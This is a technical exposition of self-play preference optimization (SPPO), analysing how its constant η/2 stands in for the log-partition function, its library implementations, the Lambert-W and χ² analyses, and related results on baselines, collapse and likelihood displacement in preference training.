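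To reproduce the paper's setting, Hugging Face's *Paper Index* recommends this option with β = 0.001, a learning rate of 5 × 10^−7 and a batch size of 64. The result differs from SPPO as Wu and colleagues ran it in several ways:

- The targets are ±500 nats for every pair, while a win rate over five responses can never give more than ±400.
- The batch size of 64 is per device. On eight GPUs that makes 512, whereas Wu and colleagues used 64 in total.
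- The trainer takes whatever pairs the dataset contains. If another model wrote them, the label says nothing about the win rate against π_t.
- One call to the trainer covers one round. The user has to write the loop that samples new responses, ranks them and starts again from the new policy.

The same class sets β to 0.1 by default, so someone who selects "sppo_hard" and changes nothing else trains with η = 10 and targets of ±5 nats, a hundredth of those in the recommended configuration.

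EasyDeL, a training library for the JAX framework, has an option with the same name, and its source code is easy to check. With a and b as the log-ratios of the winner and the loser, Zare Chavoshi (2025), in *Source code for easydel.trainers.direct_preference_optimization_trainer._fn*, writes the loss as

(a − 0.5/β)² + (b + 0.5/β)²

This is exactly the hard-label loss, again with a default β of 0.1. A comment on the function describes it as a variant of "SPO PPO", although it is unrelated to PPO. The abbreviation is easy to confuse, and AgentScope's `trinity.algorithm.policy_loss_fn.sppo_loss_fn` module implements an unrelated method called sPPO-token.

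The version in verl, a reinforcement learning library, changes the constant itself. Yang and Zhao (2025), in *Recipe*, apply it to competition mathematics and report that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 46.6 to 65.6 on the MATH dataset after 20 epochs. In the code as of mid-2025, each response has a reward of its own in place of a win rate, and the target for its log-ratio is η × (reward − soft mean), where

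soft mean = (1/η) · log( average of exp(η × reward) )

If the average covered all the responses that π_t might give to one prompt, η times the soft mean would equal log Z for that prompt. The recipe instead averages over the responses in a training batch, which mixes prompts, so the result is a rough estimate of log Z, which should differ from prompt to prompt.

There is no reason to subtract one half from a reward for correct answers, because its average can be anything, whereas win rates always average one half under the current policy. If 90% of the answers to a prompt are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, subtracting one half at η = 1 gives an average target of +0.4. Meeting these targets would mean raising the probability of nine out of ten responses by more than is possible, since probabilities must sum to one. Subtracting the soft mean instead,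 which is 0.93 in this case, gives correct answers a target of +0.07 and wrong ones −0.93.

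## What the regression learns when the constant is wrong

The SPPO loss uses η/2 in place of log Z. If a policy met every target in this loss, its probabilities would sum to Z · e^(−η/2), which exceeds one unless every response wins exactly half the time.

The problem appears with just two responses, A and B, that each start at probability 1/2, when the judge always prefers A. Counting a tie as half a win, A has a win rate of 3/4 and B of 1/4, so their targets are +η/4 and −η/4. At η = 10 these are ±2.5 nats, and meeting them would require probabilities of 6.09 for A and 0.04 for B. A language model's probabilities always add to one, so training can at best find the policy with the smallest total squared error, which differs from the exact update.

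### The same loss under another name

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, worked out where a loss of this kind ends up. Policy mirror descent is the exponential update with an ordinary reward r(x,y) in place of the win rate and τ in place of 1/η. They study a variant that they call PMD-MEAN, which replaces the log-partition with the mean reward divided by τ. The developers of the language models Kimi K1.5 and K2 trained them with this method. Its loss is

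average over y ~ π_t of ½ [ log π(y|x) − log π_t(y|x) − ( r(x,y) − mean reward )/τ ]²

If the reward is the win rate against π_t, the mean reward is exactly 1/2, and the target becomes η × (win rate − 1/2). The loss is then the SPPO loss apart from a factor of ½, which doesn't change where the minimum is. Xu and colleagues don't mention SPPO, so the connection comes from this substitution. Their single-round formulas still apply, because they hold for any reward between 0 and 1, including a win rate.

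### The Lambert-W update

For each response, d is the target η × (win rate − 1/2), u is the log-ratio, and g = e^u is the growth factor, which is the new probability divided by the old one. Xu and colleagues find the minimum with a Lagrange multiplier, and the derivation below restates theirs in SPPO's symbols.

1. The new probabilities must add to one, so the average of e^u over π_t must be 1.
2. Attach a multiplier κ to this constraint and minimize the average of ½(u − d)² + κ(e^u − 1).
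3. Set the derivative with respect to each u to zero. This gives d − u = κ e^u.
4. Multiply both sides by e^(d−u), which gives (d − u) · e^(d−u) = κ e^d.
5. The left side has the form w · e^w. The function that recovers w from w · e^w is the Lambert W function, so d − u = W(κ e^d).

The log-ratio after the round is therefore

u = d − W(κ e^d)

This is their Theorem 3.1, with their multiplier λ equal to κ/η². Exactly one value of κ makes the probabilities add to one. W has no formula in elementary functions, but it is easy to compute. W(0) is 0, and W(e) is 1 because 1 · e¹ = e. For small z, W(z) is close to z, and for large z it grows a little more slowly than log z.

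Step 3 shows most clearly how the regression differs from the exact update. Under the exact update, every response falls short of its target by the same amount, log Z − η/2. Under the regression, the shortfall is κ times the response's growth factor, so a response whose probability doubles falls short by four times as much as one whose probability halves.

When step 3 is averaged over π_t, the targets average zero and the growth factors average one, so κ equals minus the average log-ratio, which is KL(π_t ‖ π_{t+1}). Xu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the multiplier. For SPPO, this bound gives κ ≤ log Z − η/2, where the right-hand side is the error in the constant.

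### Two responses worked through

For A and B, the exact update gives A a probability of σ(η/2). With the constant, one has to solve for κ numerically.

| η | Sum of the target probabilities | A after the exact update | A after the regression with η/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 | 0.622 | 0.619 |
| 4 | 1.54 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
| 10 | 6.13 | 0.993 | 0.962 |

At η = 1 the error has little effect. At η = 10 both policies strongly favor A, but B's probability is 3.8% instead of 0.7%.

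B gains because raising it reduces the average squared error. At η = 10 the exact update misses both targets by 1.81 nats, leaving A at +0.69 and B at −4.31. Raising B to −2.57 almost removes its error. Because B's probability is so small, this lowers A's probability by only three percentage points, or 0.03 nats. The average squared error falls from 3.29 to 1.71. A cannot get near its target of +2.5 in any case, since a gain of 0.69 nats would double its starting probability to one.

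With only two responses, the regression gives the same result as an exact update with a smaller step: at η = 10, it matches the exact update at η = 6.5. This equivalence fails with a third response. Suppose A always beats B and C, B always beats C, and each starts at 1/3. At η = 10, the targets for A, B and C are +3.33, 0 and −3.33.

| Response | Exact update | Regression with η/2 |
|---|---|---|
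| A | 96.4% | 80.1% |
| B | 3.4% | 18.8% |
| C | 0.1% | 1.1% |

Under the exact update, A's log-ratio is 3.33 nats above B's, and B's is 3.33 above C's. The regression shrinks the first gap to 1.45 and the second to 2.79. It separates bad responses from mediocre ones nearly as well as the exact update does, but separates the best response from the next best much less. Using a smaller η in the exact update would not produce this pattern, because it would shrink all gaps in the same proportion.

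### A second penalty, on large increases

The Lambert-W formula gives little sense of what the policy is optimizing. Proposition 3.2 of Xu and colleagues is more useful here. In SPPO's symbols, the policy that minimizes the regression loss also maximizes

(win rate against π_t) − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π_t) − (κ/2η) · χ²(π ‖ π_t)

The first two terms are the objective of the exact update. The third is new, and contains the χ² divergence:

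χ²(π ‖ π_t) = average over y ~ π_t of ( g(y) − 1 )²

The proof sets the derivative of this objective to zero for each response and finds the equation of step 3 again. (The coefficient contains κ, which depends on the solution, so one can't choose it in advance.)

Both divergences measure distance from π_t, but χ² increases much more when a rare response becomes more likely. The KL divergence is the average of log g over the new policy, while χ² is the average of g itself, minus one. Suppose a response's probability rises from one in a million to 1%, and all the others shrink in proportion. The KL divergence is only about 0.08 nats, because the logarithm turns a growth factor of 10,000 into 9.2, while the χ² divergence is about 100. Both divergences stay small when a response loses probability. If one of two equally likely responses disappears, KL is 0.69 nats and χ² is 1.

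*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) had already combined the two penalties on purpose. It proposes χ² preference optimization to guard against overoptimization, in which a policy finds responses that the learned reward overrates. Such responses are often rare in the training data, so a penalty on large growth factors falls on them. Xu and colleagues describe PMD-MEAN as an online version of this idea that sets the strength of the penalty automatically.

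In SPPO, the strength of the χ² penalty depends on how widely the win rates vary. When η is small, κ is about half the variance of the targets, so the coefficient of χ² is about η/4 times the variance of the win rates. The penalty vanishes if the judge rates all the responses equally good and is strongest if it separates them sharply. In the example with A and B, raising η from 1 to 10 lowers the KL coefficient from 1 to 0.1 and raises the χ² coefficient from 0.015 to 0.048, so the χ² penalty partly makes up for the weaker KL penalty.

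The accidental χ² penalty, like the rest of the SPPO loss, does not tie the policy to the original model after the first round. *RSPO* (2025), which adds explicit regularization to self-play, criticizes SPPO for this because a preference model such as PairRM may be unreliable on responses unlike those of the original model.

### The same pull, seen in the loss and in its gradient

The extra caution is also visible in the loss itself. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, split the mean-reward loss into two parts. For SPPO the split is

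loss = (average squared error after subtracting the average log-ratio) + KL(π_t ‖ π)²

The first part is zero at the exact update because subtracting the average removes any constant, including log Z. The second part is zero at π_t. Minimizing their sum gives a policy between the exact update and π_t, and at that policy the KL divergence in the second part is κ.

Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, reach a similar conclusion by analyzing the gradient. In ordinary policy-gradient training, the model learns from responses it has just written, and subtracting a baseline from the reward doesn't change the average gradient. SPPO takes hundreds of gradient steps on responses that π_t wrote at the start of the round, so once the policy has moved away from π_t, the baseline does change the average gradient. Cao and colleagues show that, with a KL penalty and without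 reweighting the samples, the average gradient is zero at the optimal policy only if the baseline there equals a particular number. For one round of SPPO that number is log Z/η, whereas the constant approximation uses 1/2.

Cao and colleagues also work out what a lower baseline does. Their reference point is the average, over the sampled responses, of the reward minus the KL term. Setting the baseline a fixed amount below this average adds ordinary supervised fine-tuning on all the sampled responses, good and bad, which pulls the policy back toward the policy that generated them. They connect this to pessimism in offline reinforcement learning, where a learner avoids actions that its data rarely cover. SPPO's baseline lies below their reference point by KL(π_t ‖ π)/η. This gap is zero at the start of a round and grows as the policy moves away from π_t, so the pull back toward π_t grows too.

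The error also has an advantage for optimization. Huang and colleagues analyze models in which training adjusts only the weights on fixed features. For these models, the squared loss is convex whenever the baseline is at most the mean reward, so any local minimum is also global. SPPO's constant equals the mean reward, so it meets this condition. With the true log Z, they can prove convexity only near π_t.

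### From one round to many

Step 3 can be written as log g + κg = d. The left side increases with g, so a response with a higher win rate always has a higher growth factor. The constant changes the size of the differences between responses but not their order within a round.

The constant also keeps every full-support equilibrium as a fixed point and creates no other full-support fixed points. If a Nash policy gives every response some probability, every response has a win rate of exactly 50% against it. All the targets are then zero, log Z equals η/2, and the policy does not change. Conversely, if a round leaves a full-support policy unchanged, every growth factor is 1 and κ is zero, so every target must be zero and the policy is an equilibrium.

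Reaching such a point is another matter. Averaging step 3 over the responses of any fixed policy π gives

KL(π ‖ π_{t+1}) − KL(π ‖ π_t) = η/2 − η · (win rate of π against π_t) + κ · (average of g over π)

In the rock-paper-scissors cycle, the Nash policy wins exactly half its comparisons against any opponent, so the first two terms cancel. The last term is positive unless the policy is at equilibrium, so the latest policy still drifts away from the Nash policy, as it does under the exact update. From the earlier starting point of 50%, 25% and 25% with η = 1, the first round adds about 0.0004 nats to the distance in both cases. Smaller steps make the policy change less each round, but it still spirals outward.

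Theorem 4.1 of Wu and colleagues does not cover the loss with η/2, though this can be easy to miss in later descriptions of SPPO. *RSPO* writes the SPPO loss with log Z and says that the method converges to a Nash equilibrium. The 2024 survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* gives the loss with 1/2 instead.

For small η, however, the proof can be repaired. The growth factor is at most e^(η/2), because no response exceeds its target and no target exceeds η/2. By Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded quantities, log Z − η/2 is at most η²/8, and so κ is too. Summing the equation above over T rounds then gives, for the average policy π̄_T and any opponent π,

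P(π ≻ π̄_T) ≤ 1/2 + KL(π ‖ π_1)/(ηT) + (η/8) · e^(η/2)

With the exact update, the same argument gives η/8 for the last term. If η is of order 1/√T, the extra factor e^(η/2) approaches one, and the average policy keeps the O(1/√T) rate. So the constant does not by itself prevent convergence if the steps are small and each round finds the minimum over all possible responses. The factor e^(η/2) is 1.05 at η = 0.1 and 148 at η = 10, where the bound is vacuous.

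Huang and colleagues prove convergence for the last policy with a finite number of samples and gradient steps, but they assume a fixed reward. Their stylized version of the Kimi method comes within ε of the best possible reward if η shrinks in proportion to √ε. The number of gradient steps then grows as ε^(−3.5), compared with ε^(−3) for a pairwise loss, which has no bias to control. SPPO's reward changes with the opponent, so this guarantee doesn't extend to SPPO.

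### Why an estimate of log Z can do worse

So far the comparison has been with the true log Z, which is unknown in practice but can be estimated from a handful of samples. Xu and colleagues call the method that uses this estimate PMD-PART and compare it with PMD-MEAN for binary rewards, where an answer is correct (1) or wrong (0).

The estimate is fragile on hard mathematics problems. Suppose the model solves a problem 1% of the time, τ is 0.05, and the model generates 16 answers. Each answer's target uses an estimate from the other 15, and 86% of the time none of those 15 is correct.

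| Target for a wrong answer (nats) | Estimated log-partition | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| With the true average over all answers | −15.4 | −0.2 |
| No correct answer among the other 15 | 0 | 0 |
| One correct answer among the other 15 | −17.3 | −1.3 |

One correct answer, sampled by luck, moves the PMD-PART target for every wrong answer in the group by 17 nats. This happens because the exponential in Z gives a correct answer e^20, or about 500 million, times the weight of a wrong one. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on whether the sample contains a correct answer. If the mean reward is used instead, the same correct answer moves the target by 1.3 nats.

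Xu and colleagues turn this into a bound on the improvement from one round. The share of wrong answers shrinks by an ideal factor, and errors from too few samples, imperfect optimization and misestimated targets then add to it. PMD-PART has the better ideal factor. If 10% of answers are correct and τ is 0.05, it would raise accuracy to almost exactly 100% in one round, and PMD-MEAN to 90%. But when the number of samples is well below 1/p, where p is the accuracy, the bound on PMD-PART's target error is much larger. Above 1/p samples, PMD-PART's estimate becomes reliable and its better ideal factor matters more.

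The first bound for PMD-MEAN contains an error that remains however many samples one takes, because the raw targets differ from the Lambert-W solution. A refined analysis removes this error because probabilities must sum to one, which pulls the fitted policy back to that solution. Both analyses assume that the model can represent the ideal policy and that its log-ratios are bounded, and the rates for PMD-MEAN hold only for small τ. The analyses are more useful for explaining which method is more fragile than for predicting how many samples a real model needs.

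SPPO's constant has no sampling error because the mean win rate is 1/2 by definition, whereas PMD-MEAN must estimate the mean reward of each prompt. The individual win rates are still noisy, and an estimate of log Z computed from them would amplify that noise.

### Experiments on competition mathematics

Xu and colleagues trained two of Alibaba's open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, on mathematics problems with rewards of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. In each round, the model generated 16 answers to each of 512 prompts, and training then took 16 gradient steps before the model generated new answers. They tested the models on the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), averaging over 32 attempts at each problem.

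The main baseline was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method that compares each answer's reward with the average of its group. The other baselines were GSPO, a GRPO variant that handles whole answers instead of single tokens, and, on the smaller model, a policy gradient that generates new answers before every step.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, AIME average (%) | Qwen3-30B, AIME average (%) |
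|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 13.8 | 32.2 |
| GSPO | 13.8 | 44.0 |
| Policy gradient with new answers at every step | 18.5 | not run |
| PMD-MEAN | 17.6 to 19.6 | 42.6 to 44.0 |

The ranges cover different values of τ. On the smaller model the scores were 19.6, 17.6 and 19.6 as τ rose from 0.005 to 0.02, so differences of two points probably mean little. PMD-MEAN clearly beats GRPO, but on the smaller model it only matches the policy gradient with new answers, and on the larger model it only matches GSPO. It trained about 4.6 times faster per token than the policy gradient because it generated answers in large batches.

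For SPPO, the relevant comparison is between PMD-MEAN and PMD-PART. On Qwen2.5-7B, training remained stable with PMD-MEAN, which uses the mean reward. With PMD-PART, which uses the estimated log-partition, training was highly unstable and could collapse even at a much larger τ. Xu and colleagues also recorded how far the probabilities of answers fell in each round. The largest decreases were smaller under PMD-MEAN and grew as accuracy improved. This fits their formula, in which the probability of a wrong answer is multiplied by about e^(−p/τ) when τ is small.

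This is good evidence that a simple constant can be safer than a noisy estimate. It doesn't show that the constant is better than the true log Z, because no run used the true value. PMD-MEAN also has both a χ² penalty and less noisy targets, so the evidence doesn't separate these two explanations for the stability.

### From correct answers to win rates

The binary-reward mathematics applies exactly to SPPO in one case. Suppose a fraction p of the responses to a prompt is good and the rest are bad, good responses always beat bad ones, and responses of the same kind tie. A good response then has a win rate of 1 − p/2, and a bad one has a win rate of (1 − p)/2. The difference is 1/2 for every p, so the win rate is half the binary reward plus a constant, and SPPO with step size η is PMD-MEAN with τ = 2/η. At η = 40, a prompt with 10% good responses behaves like the mathematics problem with τ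 = 0.05, and one round raises the share of good responses to 90%. A less reliable judge narrows the difference between the win rates. If good responses beat bad ones only 75% of the time, the difference is 1/4 and the equivalent τ doubles.

Preferences between chat answers are seldom binary. PairRM gives graded probabilities and, as *S-SPPO* points out, rarely produces ties, even between equivalent answers. The Lambert-W solution and the χ² penalty still apply, because neither requires binary rewards. But the χ² penalty only limits how much a response's probability can grow. If the judge wrongly ranks one of two equivalent answers higher, the regression still favors that answer, but less strongly than the exact update would.

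Xu and colleagues attribute much of PMD-MEAN's caution to low accuracy early in training, when the mean reward is small. SPPO's mean win rate is 1/2 in every round, so the mean cannot indicate that a model is weak on a prompt. In the two-class case, the fraction of good responses, p, still affects the update through the win rates, because a rare good response has a win rate near 1 and the bad ones are just below 1/2. With graded preferences, the whole distribution of win rates matters, and no single number summarizes it as p does in the two-class case.

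Sampling creates a larger gap between the formula and actual training. The Lambert-W solution minimizes the loss over every response that π_t might write, but SPPO trains on only two responses per prompt. At η = 10, a target of +2.5 nats multiplies a response's probability by 12. A 300-token response with a probability of 10^−90 can easily reach that target, and the added probability can come from any of the countless responses outside the sample. The targets on such a sample therefore do not contradict one another.

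The contradiction returns when the model generalizes. A network that raises the probability of one good answer also raises that of many similar ones, and together these increases can require more probability than is available, even though each answer's probability is tiny. Training on only the best and worst of five responses also makes responses of middling quality absorb more of the shortfall than the formula predicts, because the loss gives less weight to errors on responses it includes less often than π_t would write them.

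## What the constant does at the step size actually used

The small worked examples above used step sizes of at most 10, where η/2 differs from log Z by about two nats. Wu and colleagues trained with η = 1,000, where the difference can be hundreds of nats. They argue that the constant doesn't have to be accurate because it serves as a baseline.

### The constant as a baseline

A policy-gradient method samples responses and changes the log-probability of each one according to how well it did. When the goal is a high win rate with a KL penalty, the average update direction is

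average over y ~ π of [ ( win rate of y − (log-ratio of y)/η − b ) · ∇ log π(y|x) ]

Here ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of y fastest. The baseline b may depend on the prompt but not on the response. Because probabilities add to one, ∇ log π(y|x) averages to zero over responses sampled from the policy. So b doesn't affect the average direction, but a good choice makes the estimate from a few samples less noisy.

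For one response, the SPPO loss is the square of log-ratio − η × (win rate − b), with b = 1/2. Its gradient is −2η times the expression in square brackets above, so a gradient-descent step on the loss is a policy-gradient step. (The factor in Wu and colleagues' equation (4.10) should be η/2, which affects only the length of the step.) In the loss with the true log-partition, (4.4), b is log Z/η. This quantity, called the soft value function, is the highest value that the win rate minus the KL penalty can reach on the prompt. Since any baseline is allowed, Wu and colleagues conclude that theirs "does not need to be exact".

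### Where the argument holds

The argument holds only while the responses come from the current policy, which in SPPO is true only at the first step of a round. If training used all the sampled responses, the constant would not change that step on average.

Suppose a policy outputs A and B equally often, and a single parameter controls the odds of A. At the start, ∇ log π is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, which averages to zero. Once the probability of A has risen to 90%, the two values are +0.1 and −0.9. The stored sample still contains as many Bs as As, so the average is now −0.4 and the baseline affects the update.

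Expanding the squares gives the size of the effect over a whole round:

SPPO loss = loss with the true log Z + 2 · (log Z − η/2) · KL(π_t ‖ π) + a constant

The KL term and its slope are both zero at π_t, which matches the first-step result. Everywhere else, the term pulls the policy back toward π_t with a strength proportional to the error in the constant. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) proves the corresponding result for REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, run on stored samples. A positive baseline pushes the policy away from the one that generated the samples, and a negative baseline pulls it closer.

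But each prompt comes up only once per round. Before it does, only training on other prompts can change how the policy responds to it, and that change may be small.

SPPO trains on the best and worst of five responses, which are not a representative sample of π_t. Suppose 10% of a model's responses are good, 80% mediocre and 10% bad. The selected responses are then about 20% good, 59% mediocre and 20% bad. The average of ∇ log π over this selection is not zero even at π_t, so the constant matters from the first step. A higher constant makes good and bad responses less likely and mediocre ones more likely.

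### The size of the error

Wu and colleagues get η/2 by assuming that a coin flip decides every comparison and taking the limit of log Z as the number of responses grows. If the responses have a strict order instead, the limit is log((e^η − 1)/η), which is about 993 at η = 1,000. Wu and colleagues note that this is close to η, but don't work out how it would affect the targets. Putting η = 1,000 into the formulas for five strictly ordered responses, with win rates from 0.9 down to 0.1, gives the following results.

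| Value used for log Z | Nats | Target of the best | Target of the worst | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| η/2 | 500 | +400 | −400 | 0 |
| Estimate from the five responses | 898.4 | +1.6 | −798.4 | −796.8 |
| Strict order, very many responses | 993.1 | −93.1 | −893.1 | −986.2 |

In the second row, e^900 is so much larger than e^700 that the best response accounts for nearly all of the sum. The estimate is therefore 900 − log 5, and the best response's target is log 5. No target based on such an estimate can exceed log K, whatever the judge's output.

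In the third row, even the winner loses probability. With a strict order, the exact update at η = 1,000 raises the probability of only those responses that win more than 99.3% of their comparisons. The best of five random responses is that good about 3% of the time. The update is roughly equivalent to drawing 1,000 responses and keeping the best, so it lowers the probability of almost every response the model generates.

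The coin-flip assumption doesn't justify the constant, at least for samples of five. Comparing five responses in pairs takes ten coin flips, which have 1,024 possible outcomes. In 24 of them, or about 2%, every response wins twice and the estimate of log Z is exactly 500. In 66%, the top score is three wins and the estimate is about 699. In the remaining 31%, one response wins all four of its comparisons and the estimate is 898.

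Agreement with η/2 appears only in enormous samples. With K responses, a coin-flip win rate differs from one half by about 1/(2√K), and the average of exp(η × deviation) is about exp(η²/(8K)). This is close to one only if K is far above η²/8, which is 125,000. At K = 125,000 itself, the error in log Z is about one nat and a typical target is only 1.4 nats. (Wu and colleagues' appendix divides the deviation by K where it should divide by 2K. Its limit is still correct.)

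One can also bound the error without assuming either an order or coin flips. If a fraction f of the responses has a win rate of at least w, then log Z is at least ηw + log f. So log Z can be within 10 nats of 500 only if fewer than one response in 10^17 has a win rate of at least 55%. A model whose answers vary at all in quality will not meet this condition, so η/2 fails to approximate log Z at this step size on practically any prompt where the judge has a preference.

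### Targets that the model cannot reach

The policy doesn't move very far toward these targets, though, because no log-ratio can exceed −log π_t(y|x). A 50-token answer could gain 400 nats only if its tokens started with an average probability of about 1 in 3,000, as in nearly random text.

The log-probability of a longer answer has more room to rise. The three policies that wrote the training responses for the Mistral model average 1,676 to 2,019 characters per answer on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, or about 420 to 500 tokens at four characters per token. At those lengths, a target of +400 is impossible if the typical token has a probability above 40 to 45%. Wu and colleagues don't report log-probabilities, so it is unclear how many targets are impossible. Such short training would not come close to even the possible ones.

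When a target is far away, the squared loss turns into something simpler. Dividing it by 2η and dropping terms that don't depend on the policy leaves, for each response,

−(win rate − 1/2) · (log-ratio) + (log-ratio)²/(2η)

The first term is ordinary likelihood training, weighted positively for responses that win more than half the time and negatively for the rest. The second penalizes large changes. For a response with a win rate of 0.9 and a log-ratio of 10 nats, the first term is −4 and the second is 0.05, so the penalty has little effect. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) similarly interprets the Kimi models' loss, which has the same form, as REINFORCE plus a squared penalty. It also notes that the mean reward approximates the log-partition term when τ, the inverse of η, is large, but SPPO's τ is only 0.001.

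So with an optimizer like Adam, which rescales gradients by their typical size, doubling the step size η to 2,000 would double every target but leave training almost unchanged. The learning rate and the number of updates would determine how far the policy moves. DPO differs because its loss saturates. With β = 0.1, a pair whose log-ratios have moved 30 nats apart has less than a tenth of its original influence on the gradient. In SPPO, with targets of ±400, the same pair keeps 96% of its original influence.

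### Why one half is still a reasonable choice

If training amounts to weighted likelihood, the baseline b, which is subtracted from each win rate, sets how much training raises winners versus lowers losers. With b = 1/2 and win rates of 0.9 and 0.1, the weights are +0.4 and −0.4. With log Z estimated from the five responses, b is 0.898 and the weights are +0.002 and −0.798, so training would almost entirely lower the loser's likelihood. With the large-sample value of log Z, both weights are negative.

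Early in a round, a constant does not have to be close to the true value to reduce variance, contrary to Wu and colleagues' caveat. If the responses have a strict order and the size of ∇ log π is unrelated to the win rate, the noise in the gradient is proportional to the average squared weight, which is 0.083 with b = 1/2 and 0.33 with b = 0.993. The more accurate value of log Z therefore makes the gradient estimate about four times noisier.

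The soft value function is the better baseline only near the optimum of the exact loss. There the win rate minus (log-ratio)/η equals log Z/η for every response, so subtracting log Z/η removes all the noise. The average of this difference over π_t starts at 1/2 and rises by KL(π_t ‖ π)/η as the policy moves. At η = 1,000, the average reaches 0.993 only when the KL divergence is 493 nats, and at 10 nats it is still only 0.51. One half is therefore close to the best simple baseline throughout training because the average stays near 1/2, not because 1/2 approximates log Z/η.

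SPPO's constant differs by up to 0.49 from the baseline that Cao and colleagues require at the optimal policy. This error would be serious if training came near that policy, but at η = 1,000 it doesn't. Cao and colleagues also give a performance guarantee for a baseline shifted slightly below the group average, provided the shift shrinks as one over the square root of the number of prompts. For 20,000 prompts with five responses each, their formula gives a shift of about 0.003. SPPO's constant has that shift once the policy is 3 nats from π_t.

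### A tipping point at the mean reward

A more worrying result concerns the weighted-likelihood term on its own. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, study the objective

average over y ~ μ of [ (reward of y − V) · log π(y) ]

where μ is an older policy that wrote the samples and V is the baseline. They prove that training has a tipping point where V equals the average reward under μ. Below it, the policy settles on a mixture of responses with a higher average reward than before. At the tipping point, it generally collapses onto a single response, the one with the largest product of old probability and reward above V. This need not be the best response, since a common answer that is slightly above average can beat a rare excellent one. If V is higher still, the final policy depends on where training started.

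The first test of this was a toy problem with 100 options and an average reward of about 0.54. The final policy kept many options for every V below that average and only one for every V above it. Repeating the procedure for 40 rounds didn't recover the lost options.

Their language-model experiments used competition and high-school mathematics, with eight answers per prompt, a reward of +1 or −1, and a sampling policy refreshed every 250 steps. With the baseline at the group's mean reward, all seven runs of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct collapsed. Seven runs with the baseline lowered by 0.1 stayed stable. The collapsed policies had also lost diversity.

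SPPO's baseline of one half equals the mean win rate, so it is at the tipping point. SPPO formally differs from Arnal and colleagues' method only in its squared penalty, which offers little protection at η = 1,000. In the example where A always beats B and each start with probability one half, the minimum of the SPPO loss gives B a probability of about 10^−109.

SPPO probably avoids collapse because it stops early. It trains for only three rounds of about 310 updates each, and Arnal and colleagues saw collapse with the baseline at the mean reward only at the very end of their runs. Their result doesn't transfer directly, because they trained on right-or-wrong answers and SPPO uses graded win rates. But it does mean that the baseline argument alone can't explain why SPPO is stable, since the same argument would imply that the baseline was harmless in their runs too.

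Wu and colleagues place the right value of the constant between η/2 and η, depending on how orderly the preferences are, but the experiments of Arnal and colleagues suggest a value below η/2. Their shift of 0.1 on a reward scale from −1 to +1 corresponds to 0.05 on the win-rate scale. Applying it would replace η/2 with 0.45η and change targets of ±400 to +450 and −350.

Le Roux and colleagues attribute the danger to negative weights, because a likelihood objective can improve without limit by driving one bad response toward zero probability. They multiply the weight of each bad response by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, capped at one. A response that has lost 5 nats then keeps 0.7% of its weight. In SPPO, a losing response with a target of −400 keeps 99% of its weight after the same drop, and the squared loss stops lowering its probability only once it has lost 400 nats.

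### SPPO as half of IPO plus one more term

The pairwise form of the loss shows what the constant contributes when training uses two responses per prompt. Let a and b now stand for the log-ratios of the winner and the loser, each divided by η. With hard labels, Wu and colleagues write the two losses as

SPPO: (a − 1/2)² + (b + 1/2)²

IPO: (a − b − 1)²

For any two numbers p and q, p² + q² = (p − q)²/2 + (p + q)²/2. Setting p = a − 1/2 and q = b + 1/2 gives

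(a − 1/2)² + (b + 1/2)² = (a − b − 1)²/2 + (a + b)²/2

The first part is half the IPO loss, with the target as Wu and colleagues write it. That target corresponds to a step size of 2η in the original IPO paper's convention. The second part is smallest when the two log-ratios add to zero, meaning the winner's log-probability rises by as many nats as the loser's falls.

The same split works for any pair of targets. One part of the loss fits the difference between the log-ratios to the difference between the targets, and the other fits the sum of the log-ratios to the sum of the targets. The value used for log Z cancels from the difference and appears twice in the sum, so in pair training the constant affects only the target for the sum. The difference part, which is half the IPO loss, is the same whatever constant is used.

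This alters the credit for one of SPPO's advertised strengths. Wu and colleagues argue that it raises the likelihood of the preferred response because it treats each response separately instead of subtracting one from the other. But a loss with the true log Z also treats each response separately, and its target for the sum is

η × (sum of the two win rates − 1) − 2 · (log Z − η/2)

When the two win rates are equally far from one half, the first term vanishes and the rest is never positive. With the exact log Z, the sum for the five ordered responses would be −986 nats, and the winner's log-probability would fall by 93 nats. The loss raises the winner's probability only because it uses the wrong value of log Z.

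### When both responses become less likely

There is good evidence that the problem Wu and colleagues want to avoid is real. They cite Pal and colleagues (2024), who found that DPO lowers the likelihood of the losing response while barely changing that of the winning one. *DPO-Shift* (2025) finds that both responses become much less likely after DPO, on training and test data.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*, and study where the lost probability goes. In their simplest experiments, they used DPO to train a model on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the largest drop in the probability of "No" during training was from 0.85 to 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. IPO gave similar results. In a larger experiment, they trained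 Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs in which the preferred response was usually a refusal of an unsafe request. The model's refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from refusals to answers that complied.

The cause is that responses share parameters. Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of the winner's and the loser's log-probabilities. A small step on one pair changes the winner's log-probability in proportion to

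(winner's target) · |g_w|² + (loser's target) · (g_w · g_l)

With targets of ±400, the winner's probability rises only if g_w · g_l is smaller than |g_w|². It falls when the loser resembles the winner and has a larger gradient. Razin and colleagues derive a score of the same form, the inner product of the model's internal representations of the two responses minus the squared length of the winner's. Pairs with a high score contribute most to displacement.

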